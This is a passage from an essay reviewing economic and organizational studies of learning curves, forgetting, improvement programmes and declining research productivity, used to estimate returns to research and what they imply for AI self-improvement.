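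The fastest hospital was slower than average for its first seven cases, according to INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001). By its fiftieth case, it needed about 132 minutes, compared with an average of 220 across the sample. If its times followed a power law, the drop from 143 to 132 minutes between cases 40 and 50 implies a progress ratio of about 78%, close to Wright's figure for airplanes.

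This community hospital performed 1,200 heart operations a year. Its surgeon chose people who had worked well together before, and kept the team that had attended the training unchanged for the first 15 cases. One of the slowest learners was a nationally known academic centre. It picked staff largely by availability, and only three of the four core members who had trained were present at the first operation. The team held no meetings to discuss cases beforehand. Its surgeon also avoided repetition, saying, "I try to do something new on every case."

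These portraits are suggestive, but two hospitals chosen for their results cannot show which of the many differences between them mattered. Pisano and colleagues also measured only procedure time. Faster surgery is cheaper and generally better for patients, but an organization can sometimes save time by doing worse work, as happened with the Liberty ships. Thompson found that lower quality at the Calship yard made serious fractures that threatened the crew's lives more likely.

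A team of AI systems could easily keep the same members for 15 cases or 15,000. It could also share what it learned far more widely than a human team could. The 660 operations averaged about 41 per hospital. If each of the 16 teams had learned fully from all 660, it would have had 16 times as much experience, or four more doublings. On an 80% curve, that would have cut procedure times by a further 59%.

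However, the hospitals could make that gain only once. Another 20% cut would take another 660 operations, each on a real patient. Copies of an AI model that pool their experience would face the same limit.

### How quickly know-how is lost

A simple learning curve assumes that experience lasts forever, so a ship built three years ago counts as much as one built last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple challenged this in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), a study of the yards that built Liberty ships. They let the stock of experience shrink over time:

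E(t) = ρ E(t−1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the yard's effective experience in month t, q(t) is its output that month, and ρ (rho) is the share of earlier experience that survives from one month to the next. A ρ of 1 gives the ordinary learning curve. Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated ρ at about 0.75, so about 3% of a yard's experience would remain a year later.

Forgetting changes the shape of the learning curve as well as its position. If a plant produces the same amount every month, its effective experience rises until the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, and then the plant stops improving. Effective experience levels off at q/(1−ρ), where q is monthly output and ρ is the share of experience retained from one month to the next. The table compares the Liberty ship estimate with Benkard's for a civilian airliner.

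| Case | Experience left after a month | Experience left after a year | Most experience a steady plant can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 75% | 3% | 4 months of output |
| Lockheed L-1011 (Benkard) | 96% | 61% | 25 months of output |
| No forgetting | 100% | 100% | No limit |

After ten years of steady production, a plant that lost none of its experience would have 120 months' worth. On an 80% learning curve, its unit cost would be about 40% lower than if it had lost experience at the L-1011's rate, and about two-thirds lower than if it had lost experience at the Liberty ships' rate.

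Benkard had unusually good data because Lockheed recorded the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStars it built between 1970 and 1984. Yearly output fluctuated between 4 and 42 airplanes. At first, the labour hours looked like a classic learning curve. The 112th airplane, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 direct labour hours, about a sixth of the first one's total. After that, labour per airplane began to rise.

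There were several possible explanations besides forgetting. A strike stopped work for the last three months of 1977, but production was already very low because of a slump in air travel, and a later peak in labour hours came in March 1980, long after the strike. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its books during the slump, hours per airplane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. Economies of scale fit the first half of the record, when higher output went with fewer hours per airplane, but in the second half both rose.

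*Learning and Forgetting* attributes much of the increase to the loss of experienced workers. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them. Union rules increased the effect, because senior workers could move into better jobs when the company hired and displace junior workers when it made cuts. A single vacancy could put as many as ten people into new positions. Some assemblies also took up to four weeks, so a worker repeated the job only a few times a year and may have forgotten parts of it in between.

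The size of the effect in shipbuilding is disputed, since Thompson later found much less forgetting there. The cause is also uncertain. If know-how leaves with the workers, yards with more turnover should have lost more of it, but Argote, Beckman and Epple found no significant effect of hiring and firing. Changes in equipment and quality at the shipyards also make it harder to tell what happened to the workforce's knowledge. The case for substantial forgetting is stronger for the L-1011 than for the Liberty ships, because the L-1011's output swung widely and there are separate labour figures for every airplane.

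Smooth production records are not enough to separate learning from forgetting. Benkard points out that the same military data could fit a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting or a rate of 25% with 5% forgetting. An AI workforce that forgot nothing would follow the 25% curve, raising r from about 0.32 to about 0.42, still well short of the break-even value of 1.

A company can store a trained model exactly and run it again years later, so AI labour need not lose skills through layoffs or retirement. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever one copy works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless it is saved in notes, code or the training data for a later model. The effect is like staff turnover, but far faster than Lockheed's. Good records are the obvious remedy, as they were at the car plant.

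Even perfectly stored knowledge can also become less relevant. Knowing how to tune one kind of model is less valuable once the company switches to another, just as remembering exactly how to build the L-1011 would not have been enough for Lockheed to build a different airplane.

### Transfer to other sites and new products

Organizations also benefit unevenly from one another's experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that shipyards that opened later started out more productive than the early yards had, evidently because they had learned something from the early yards. But once a yard was building ships, it showed no sign of benefiting from what other yards learned later.

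Ownership seems to have affected how learning spread in a much simpler business. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple) followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of the same corporation but had 10 different owners. A store's unit costs fell as it gained experience and as other stores with the same owner did, but not as stores with different owners did. Stores with a common owner have more reason to talk to each other, and their managers are more likely to meet.

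These barriers could nearly disappear between copies of one AI model inside one company, because a discovery by one copy could reach all the others as soon as it entered a shared record. The barriers would remain between rival companies, since a company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret. Whether AI labour speeds up transfer across an industry therefore depends more on who owns the systems than on how easy they are to copy.

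Experience is harder to transfer between products because the task changes. Lockheed made four main versions of the L-1011. Three shared a fuselage and differed mainly in parts such as fuel tanks, landing gear and engines. The fourth, introduced in 1978, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard found that experience with one version carried over only partly to another, even though the same plants built them on the same production line. Workers were therefore less productive when a new version was introduced, which explains part of the rise in labour hours after the 112th airplane.

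AI developers also replace their products often. Some of what they know about one model, such as how to organize data or find faults in training code, should still apply to the next. Other knowledge, such as which settings work best at a given size, may need retesting. AI researchers could carry over all their notes, but they would still have to run experiments to find out which were still true.

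## Studies of organizations that invest in getting better at improving

Lockheed's workers and the heart-surgery teams improved while doing their regular work. Recursive self-improvement also requires putting some effort into making later improvement easier. Some organizations have tried this, and one early attempt followed the idea almost literally.

### Engelbart's tools for building tools

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work. He wanted to start with four to six programmers who would build tools for programmers. Each tool that worked would help the group build the next one. He recommended that the group adopt more scientific methods if no gain was obvious after a year or so.

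Engelbart then led a skilled team with this aim for many years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, but he kept the idea. *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1991) divides an organization's work into three activities. A is the core business, B improves A, and C improves B, for instance by finding better ways to run pilot projects or record lessons. The Engelbarts thought C should concentrate on skills that all three activities use, so that one improvement would help all three.

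Suppose B makes the core business 10% more productive every year. After ten years, the business is 2.6 times as productive. If C also makes B 10% more effective each year, the annual gains are 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on, and the business ends up 4.4 times as productive. Engelbart and Engelbart gave no measurements of how much C improves B in practice, and the example leaves out the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

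*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which the two drew opposite lessons from Engelbart's career. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can undercut most industries. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone. Engelbart understood early what computers could do and put a capable team to work on it, but the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI systems should be able to do without that community.

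Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the world, but he attributed this to how much of the work the tools did not improve. A text editor makes it easier to move a paragraph, but the writer still has to think of the argument. If fighting the typewriter was only a tenth as large a share of the intellectual labour as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. The team also depended on outsiders for most of its technology. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% better at creating it adds only 0.5% to the total. In Yudkowsky's terms, k was far below 1. He argued that a tool that was itself a mind could also take over the thinking, and eventually much of the work that outsiders do.

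We can't settle the argument from one team that lost its funding, and Engelbart's inventions did spread, at the ordinary pace of the computer industry. Yudkowsky's explanation predicts that the loop will strengthen as AI systems take over more of the thinking, while Hanson's predicts that it will stay weak for as long as the necessary small insights come from many separate users and suppliers. AI companies that use their own models to build the next ones have already handed more of the thinking to machines than Engelbart did, but they still depend on other firms for chips.

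### The capability trap

Engelbart's programmers could spend all their time on tools, but in most organizations the same hours have to cover both improvement and production. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies to explain why those hours so often go to production instead of improvement. Repenning and Sterman call the result the capability trap.

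Output depends on the hours people spend producing and on the capability of the process they use. An extra hour of production raises output immediately but only once, while an hour spent on improvement can raise the output of every later hour after people have found the cause of a problem and tested a fix. Capability declines unless someone maintains it, because machines wear out and procedures become outdated.

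When output falls short of its target, managers press for more. People first give up breaks and work overtime. Once they have no spare time left, they skip maintenance, training and meetings about improvement. This works at first, since a neglected machine usually keeps running for a while. Then breakdowns increase, output falls short again, managers press again, and people spend even less time on improvement. The loop can also run the other way. A more capable process meets its target with time to spare, which people can spend on further improvement.

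Three hypothetical teams each work 100 hours a week and start by making one unit per hour of production. Their productivity falls by 2% a month without upkeep, and every 10 hours a week they spend on improvement adds 2% a month. The first team spends 10 hours a week on improvement, which is enough to keep its productivity level. The second moves to 20 hours, and the third stops spending time on improvement.

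| Month | Weekly output with 10 hours of improvement | With 20 hours | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
| 7 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| 13 | 90 | 101 | 78 |
| 25 | 90 | 129 | 62 |

After three months, the team that invested more has produced 9% less than the steady team, and the team that stopped investing has produced 9% more. A manager who reviewed results quarterly would reward the wrong one. The second team's total output does not catch up with the first's until the thirteenth month. (Its later gains are also too generous, because in this example improvement never gets harder.)

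Managers find it hard to learn from such episodes. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, pressure from a manager adds the equivalent of six hours of productive work per person per week. Two of those hours come from greater effort and four from dropping training and improvement. The manager attributes all six to effort, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When capability declines months later, the manager blames the staff again.

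The chemical company Du Pont was in the trap in 1991. It spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. A team there built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game in which employees could experience the dip and the recovery in a few hours. In plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. In 23 comparable plants that did not adopt it, the corresponding changes were a 5% rise in time between failures and a 7% rise in costs.

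Du Pont is one of the few organizations that seem to have changed the slope of their own learning curve. If operating experience is treated as the effort, the figures imply an r of about 0.16 with the programme and 0.07 without it. Repenning and Sterman do not report that Du Pont chose the plants at random, so the better plants may have had keener managers to begin with. Even if the programme caused the whole difference, and so more than doubled r, r was still far below 1.

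An oil refinery that BP owned in Lima, Ohio, had a larger backlog of improvements. After it adopted the same game in 1994, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. By 1998 its pumps were running for 58 months between failures, up from 12. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off waste butane, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but believed they had no time or resources for it.

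AI labour could clear a backlog like Lima's quickly, because the refinery lacked people with time to spare. But these returns would end once the backlog was gone. Some of the dip would also remain, since a plant still has to stop a pump to service it.

### Slow feedback

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, compared two programmes under one executive at a division of an American carmaker, so the company and its leader were roughly constant. They deliberately chose a clear success and a disappointment, so the comparison cannot show how common either is.

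The success was in manufacturing. The executive found that one sample product took 18 days to make, and that the factory was adding value to it for only 0.5% of that time. Plants began measuring the delays, and the pilot plant cut its production time by more than half in the first year. Between 1988 and 1995, the division's average production time fell from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the company could do without two of five planned factories.

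The executive then asked the product developers to raise their output by 50% in two years. Their programme was closer to Engelbart's C activity. Engineers were supposed to document each new technology and put it on a "bookshelf" for later projects to reuse. But the shelf was nearly empty when the first projects began, and engineers with deadlines had little time to fill it. They also had to learn new design software while doing their usual work. None of the engineers Repenning and Sterman interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their job.

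The delay before results appeared was an important difference. A factory supervisor could try a change and see its effect within weeks, but a contribution to the bookshelf helped only years later, on someone else's project. AI systems could write the entries with little effort, but someone would still have to test each technology before others relied on it, as with remedies at the steel-wire factory.

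### Improvement half-lives and Analog Devices

Some processes do improve at a predictable pace. When a team removes the causes of defects one after another, the defect rate tends to halve over equal periods of time. Schneiderman noticed this pattern in 1984 in a chart from Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard, where a team reducing soldering defects on circuit boards had started at two per board, as he recounts in *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method*. *Schneiderman's Half-life Method* (1999) contrasts the pattern with the experience curve that had shaped most business strategy since the Second World War.

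This happens because a few causes usually produce most of the defects. If the largest cause accounts for 30% of them and a team removes it in four months, the defect rate falls by 30%. If each subsequent largest cause also accounts for 30% of the remaining defects and takes four months to remove, the rate halves about every eight months. According to Repenning and Sterman, the half-life is often under a year for something as simple as the yield of a machine tool, and several years for product development.

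A constant half-life looks far more favourable than a learning curve, because a team of fixed size keeps halving the defect rate at the same pace. Idea difficulty, β, is therefore zero by this measure. But each halving adds less usable output than the last. If 10% of a factory's units are defective, the first halving raises usable output by 5.6%, the second by 2.6% and the third by 1.3%. Removing every defect would raise it by only 11% in total. An AI company could see a similar pattern if it halved the number of failed training runs every few months.

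Schneiderman applied the method at Analog Devices, a maker of integrated circuits where he was vice president for quality. The company set five-year goals based on half-lives of nine to twelve months, which would cut defects by a factor of 32 to 100. Sterman, Repenning and Kofman (1997), in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs*, report that the share of usable chips doubled, production time halved and defects fell tenfold. Yet profits and the share price fell, Analog laid off many workers, and commitment to the quality programme collapsed.

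Sterman and colleagues argue that the success in manufacturing caused much of this trouble. Analog doubled its effective production capacity in less than three years, and the differing half-lives suggest that it could not create new products fast enough to fill that capacity. A factory that can make twice as many chips but doesn't get twice as many orders needs fewer workers. Workers who have seen improvement followed by layoffs have a good reason to stop helping with it.

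Schneiderman reports a different explanation from inside the company in *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?* (strategy+business). When progress levelled off after nearly four years, the 21 members of the executive group concluded that they themselves had shown too little commitment. Both explanations may be right. AI workers would presumably not hold back for fear of losing their jobs, but a company whose AI systems improved one stage of its work much faster than the rest would face the same imbalance.

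### Better management in Indian textile mills

Case studies leave open whether the improvement programme caused the gain. *Does Management Matter?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a randomized experiment on large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant in the experiment. They spent another four months at the randomly chosen treatment plants, helping managers adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording the causes of defects, scheduling maintenance and tracking yarn stocks.

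Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. A factory on an 80% learning curve would need about 63% more cumulative output to achieve the same gain. The experiment covered only 17 firms, so the 17% estimate is imprecise, but random assignment makes it better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons at Du Pont. Bloom and colleagues concluded that a lack of information had been the main obstacle, since owners had not heard of some practices or did not believe that they would be profitable.

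In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) revisited the plants about nine years after the experiment began. The treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants. The practices had often spread to other plants in the same firm but seldom to other firms. Managers most often blamed staff turnover and directors' lack of time for the dropped practices.

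If the losses were steady, the plants dropped about 7% of the adopted practices each year, compared with the 39% of its L-1011 experience that Lockheed lost each year. A plant can keep recording defects even when its products and workers change. But the consultants brought in methods that firms elsewhere had used for decades. A company at the frontier of AI research has no such proven methods to adopt, so it would have to invent and test its own.

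### Seven generations of memory chips

If organizations get better at learning, each new product should start out cheaper or improve faster than the one before. Memory chips are a good test because manufacturers have repeatedly replaced one generation with a closely related successor. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, 1994) uses quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992.

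Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of a firm's cumulative output, the same rate Wright found for airplanes in 1936. Half a century of industrial experience had evidently not made the typical learning curve steeper, although an average can obscure a gradual rise. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation helped firms only weakly with the next, except in two of the seven cases. Firms mostly had to start a new learning curve each time.

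Chip capacity nevertheless rose from about 4,000 bits to 16 million in eighteen years, or twelve doublings. Most of that progress came from new designs and new production equipment, and learning curves within each generation do not capture it. The study is therefore strong evidence that practice did not compound across generations, but it provides much less evidence about research, which is what AI systems would have to make compound.

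### When refinement crowds out search

A company that is very good at making its current product may be slow to try the next one. March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that refining a familiar method (exploitation) brings quick and fairly certain returns, whereas searching for a new one (exploration) brings slower and less certain returns. Suppose a plant makes 100 units a day by an old method, and a new method would yield 80 at first and 150 after a year's practice. If the plant compares the methods by what each would produce that day, it will keep the old one, and each refinement to the old method widens the gap.

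March also built a model in which learning too quickly reduces what an organization eventually knows. Fifty people start with beliefs about 30 yes-or-no questions, and those beliefs are no better than chance. The organization has a shared code, such as its rules and procedures, which starts out blank. In each period, people adopt some of the code's answers, and the code moves towards the majority view of the people whose answers are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone agrees, even if some of the answers are wrong.

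In repeated simulations, the organization ended up with more knowledge when people adopted the code slowly. The code improves only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and fast learners come to agree with it before their knowledge has been added. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed. Fast learners benefited most from this gain even though slow learners contributed most of it, so individuals had little incentive to learn slowly.

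This is a drawback of the rapid sharing that makes AI labour attractive. In March's model, giving every copy of an AI system the same update at once would end the search almost immediately. A company could preserve some variety by running different models, or by keeping some groups of copies apart for a while. It could also run experiments to check answers against reality, which nobody in March's model does. A shared mistake would then last only until someone tested it.

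### The value of learning faster

Faster learning could still be worth a great deal. Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, estimate how much output would rise if AI let young firms learn quickly what they now learn over many years. In their model, the technology gives new firms the productivity they would otherwise reach at maturity. It also identifies in advance the ones that would fail young, so that they never open. The ratio of the new level of output to the old is

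(y × ℓ)^(1−ν)

where y is the size of mature firms relative to the average, ℓ is their lifespan relative to the average, and ν (nu) measures how far a firm can grow before extra workers add much less output. In American data for 2023, workplaces more than 46 years old were about three times as large as the average and could expect to last about seven times as long. With ν at the standard value of 0.75, output would be 21^0.25, or roughly twice as high.

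That doubling depends on compressing more than 46 years of learning into a firm's start. Output would rise by 60% if the technology replaced only the first 20 years of learning, and by 22% if it replaced only the first five. About a quarter of the gain comes from higher productivity, and the rest comes from having more firms, because firms last longer on average. Much of the estimate therefore depends on AI being able to predict which businesses will fail, but a new business may fail for reasons nobody could have known before it opened.

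Beraja and Talamàs ask what would happen if firms learned the same things they do now, but sooner. They leave out faster scientific discovery. Earlier learning would raise the level of output but would not make it grow faster from then on. For growth to accelerate, firms would also have to learn things that no mature firm yet knows.

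## Research input and output over decades: falling research productivity

The best-known study of research effort and results over decades is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They compared the two in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy, and found research productivity falling almost everywhere. Critics of the intelligence explosion often cite this result, but the same figures imply very different values of r in different fields.

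### How Bloom and colleagues count effort and output

Bloom and colleagues start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant (a β of zero), which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth forever.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers". Clancy's similarly titled OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the calculation. If an industry spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000, its effective number of researchers is 1,000 both times. This differs from a headcount because some of the money pays for equipment and materials. The method usefully gives less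 weight to less able researchers, who tend to earn less.

Output is the percentage growth in whatever the research is meant to improve, such as crop yields. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises this measure by a constant percentage. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

### What the accounts show

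For the US economy, research output is the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but that growth did not rise. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

National figures could be misleading because the number of products may grow along with the number of researchers, leaving each product with as many researchers as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at narrower fields.

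"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in chips using Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It adds up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of each conglomerate's research. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the doubling time stayed roughly constant, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting the industry's research gave a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

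Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009, and 6-fold for wheat, but yield growth showed no lasting increase. The rise in research is much smaller if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. On that broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose.

The medical studies measure research productivity as years of life saved per publication or clinical trial. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. However, cancer research productivity had risen in the decade before 1985. Publication counts are a rough measure of effort, since researchers may write more papers without doing more research. According to Clancy, the number of papers per author was stable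 through the twentieth century and has risen slightly since.

Finally, Bloom and colleagues compared research spending at publicly traded US firms with growth in their sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell 9-fold on average and rose at only about 12% of firms. This is the least convincing of the accounts, because a firm's sales can grow when it enters a new market, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank.

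### Fewer drugs per dollar

Drug development has a longer record of decline. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. The paper called this pattern Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

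The decline happened while many of the industry's tools improved enormously. Scannell noted in a later essay for the OECD that the cost of DNA sequencing had fallen even faster than the cost of computing.

Bloom and colleagues found a smaller decline in research productivity for drug approvals. It fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was a fifth of its 1970 level. Their data start 20 years later, and they adjusted spending for wages, which usually rise faster than prices.

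The decline seems to have stopped, at least for now. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023. It found that efficiency had stabilized, but many drugs still failed late in testing. It put the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the industry's return on research investment recovered to 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% excluding GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. A few very profitable drugs can raise the financial return without making the next drug easier to find, and the cost per drug was still rising.

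The usual explanation for the decline in drug research productivity is that researchers found the easy drugs first. *When Quality Beats Quantity* objects that this argument is often circular, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research has become less efficient. It adds that a good existing drug makes a new one less valuable without making it harder to discover. The paper puts more weight on how well laboratory tests predict what a drug will do in patients. If they predict badly, a company that screens a hundred times as many compounds will mostly find more false leads. In Decoding Bio's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell similarly says that AI trained on data from poor biological models would only produce wrong answers faster.

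### From research productivity to r

The fall in research productivity measures how much harder a given percentage improvement has become. Finding r also requires knowing how much the technology improved over the same period.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. So r, the number of density doublings per doubling of effort, is about 5, far above the break-even value of 1.

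By 2014, the same percentage gain in chip density took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, but a chip held about two million times as many transistors. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the number of transistors per chip, it would have outgrown the required effort by a factor of more than 100,000.

Using a different measure of effort changes r but does not bring it near 1. The 8-fold and 26-fold estimates give r values of 7 and 4.5. Counting only Intel's research, which started from almost nothing and rose 347-fold, still gives 2.5. The calculation also assumes that cumulative effort grew as fast as annual effort, which may be wrong for an industry that was young in 1971. If all chip research before 1971 equaled five years' work at the 1971 rate, r would be about 3.7.

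The table shows the results for other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. They assume no loss from duplicated work, so r is 1/β.

| Field and period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.29 |
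| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Wheat, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Firms' sales, three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Firms' employment, three decades | 4-fold | 18-fold | 1.8 | 0.56 |

Research productivity fell more for chips than for wheat, even though chips have by far the highest r. Bloom and colleagues also noted this pattern, finding that chips had the mildest diminishing returns of all their cases. Chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry expanded it so quickly, and the expansion was worthwhile because demand for better chips kept growing.

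In the whole economy, by contrast, productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the research effort needed for each further percentage gain rose 41-fold. If an AI system's research ability followed the economy's r of 0.29, each doubling would take about five times as long as the previous one, compared with 57% as long at the chip industry's r of 5.

Falling research productivity therefore shows that β is above zero. Self-improvement would slow down only if β were also larger than λ, which falling productivity does not show.

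### Exponential or linear progress

Some critics question the use of exponential growth as the benchmark, for example in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper. Clancy explains the disagreement using American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Yields went from about 100 bushels to 150, so annual growth fell from 1.5% to 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' standard, ideas were getting harder to find. Their critics would say that nothing had changed, since the same research effort was still adding the same number of bushels each year.

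For economic growth, the choice of standard depends partly on what one wants to explain. For recursive self-improvement, the linear standard corresponds to β = 1, where the level of technology drops out of the idea production function and a fixed research staff adds the same absolute amount every year. Without duplication, β = 1 also means r = 1, so research that is "no harder than before" by the critics' standard is exactly at the break-even point for an intelligence explosion.

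This means that in any field that has grown steadily, r is above 1 if absolute progress per unit of effort is rising and below 1 if it is falling. Chip research has an r clearly above 1, because the number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously. In drug development, r is below 1. Bloom and colleagues count new drugs rather than percentage growth in drugs, and the number approved each year showed little trend while effort rose ninefold. Cancer research after 1985 also has an r below 1, because the years of life saved per trial fell.

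Clancy's figures for corn give an r of about 1, but Bloom and colleagues' figures give between 0.14 and 0.22. The difference comes mostly from which research is counted as effort. Total American agricultural research was flat, while research aimed at raising corn yields grew several-fold.

Clancy's review covers many other measures, and in most of them steady percentage growth has required more and more effort. Studies of firms in China and Germany found the same pattern as in the United States. In science, the share of Nobel Prizes awarded for work published in the previous 20 years fell from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50%. Clancy cautions that none of these studies counts ideas directly, and that research productivity may have fallen because research institutions got worse, not because fewer discoveries remain.

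A narrow measure can also miss progress that takes a different form. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares fields of research to musical genres. Progressive rock is less innovative than it was in the 1970s, but newer genres have made up for it. Similarly, fitting more transistors on a chip may get harder while computers can still be improved in other ways. But the economy-wide figures should include the gains from switching to new technologies, and they also show a steep decline in research productivity.

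### Harder to find, or harder to turn into growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so if farmers are slow to buy a better seed, the research behind it looks unproductive by this method. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to measure ideas separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025). They linked US patents to Census Bureau records from 1977 to 2021 covering all private-sector firms with employees, then examined how research spending related to patents and how patents related to growth.

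They found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar had risen across all firms. Earlier studies had reported a decline in patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues saw a similar decline when they looked only at publicly traded firms, but those firms' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55% over the period. The effect of extra spending within a firm also grew. In the late 1970s, a doubling of a firm's research spending went with about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 39% more. (These are correlations, as Fort and colleagues say.)

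The quality of patents does not seem to have fallen either. One measure counts a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. According to Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Total patents per research dollar rose by about 50% at the average firm, but the ratio varies so much that the data are stronger evidence against a steep fall than for a rise.

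Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that patents do not explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues show that something common to all firms held growth back. One possibility they raise is that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity, which may be right but goes beyond what Fort and colleagues show.

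Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the returns on research in American manufacturing had doubled since the 1970s. They offer another explanation for falling research productivity, arguing that inventions now become obsolete sooner because rivals replace them. Nokia, for example, dropped its cheap smartphones once Apple and Google had better products. If so, research can be very profitable for each firm even though much of the gain comes at other firms' expense. Ando, Bessen and Wang also ask why companies would keep increasing their research budgets if research productivity were really falling by 8 to 10% a year.

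Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of effort rose. This ratio is an absolute measure of output, so if patents were a good measure of technology, its rise would imply an r above 1. An r above 1 is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' finding that steady percentage growth takes more and more effort. But a patent shows only that an invention is new and worth protecting, not how much it improves anything. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find.

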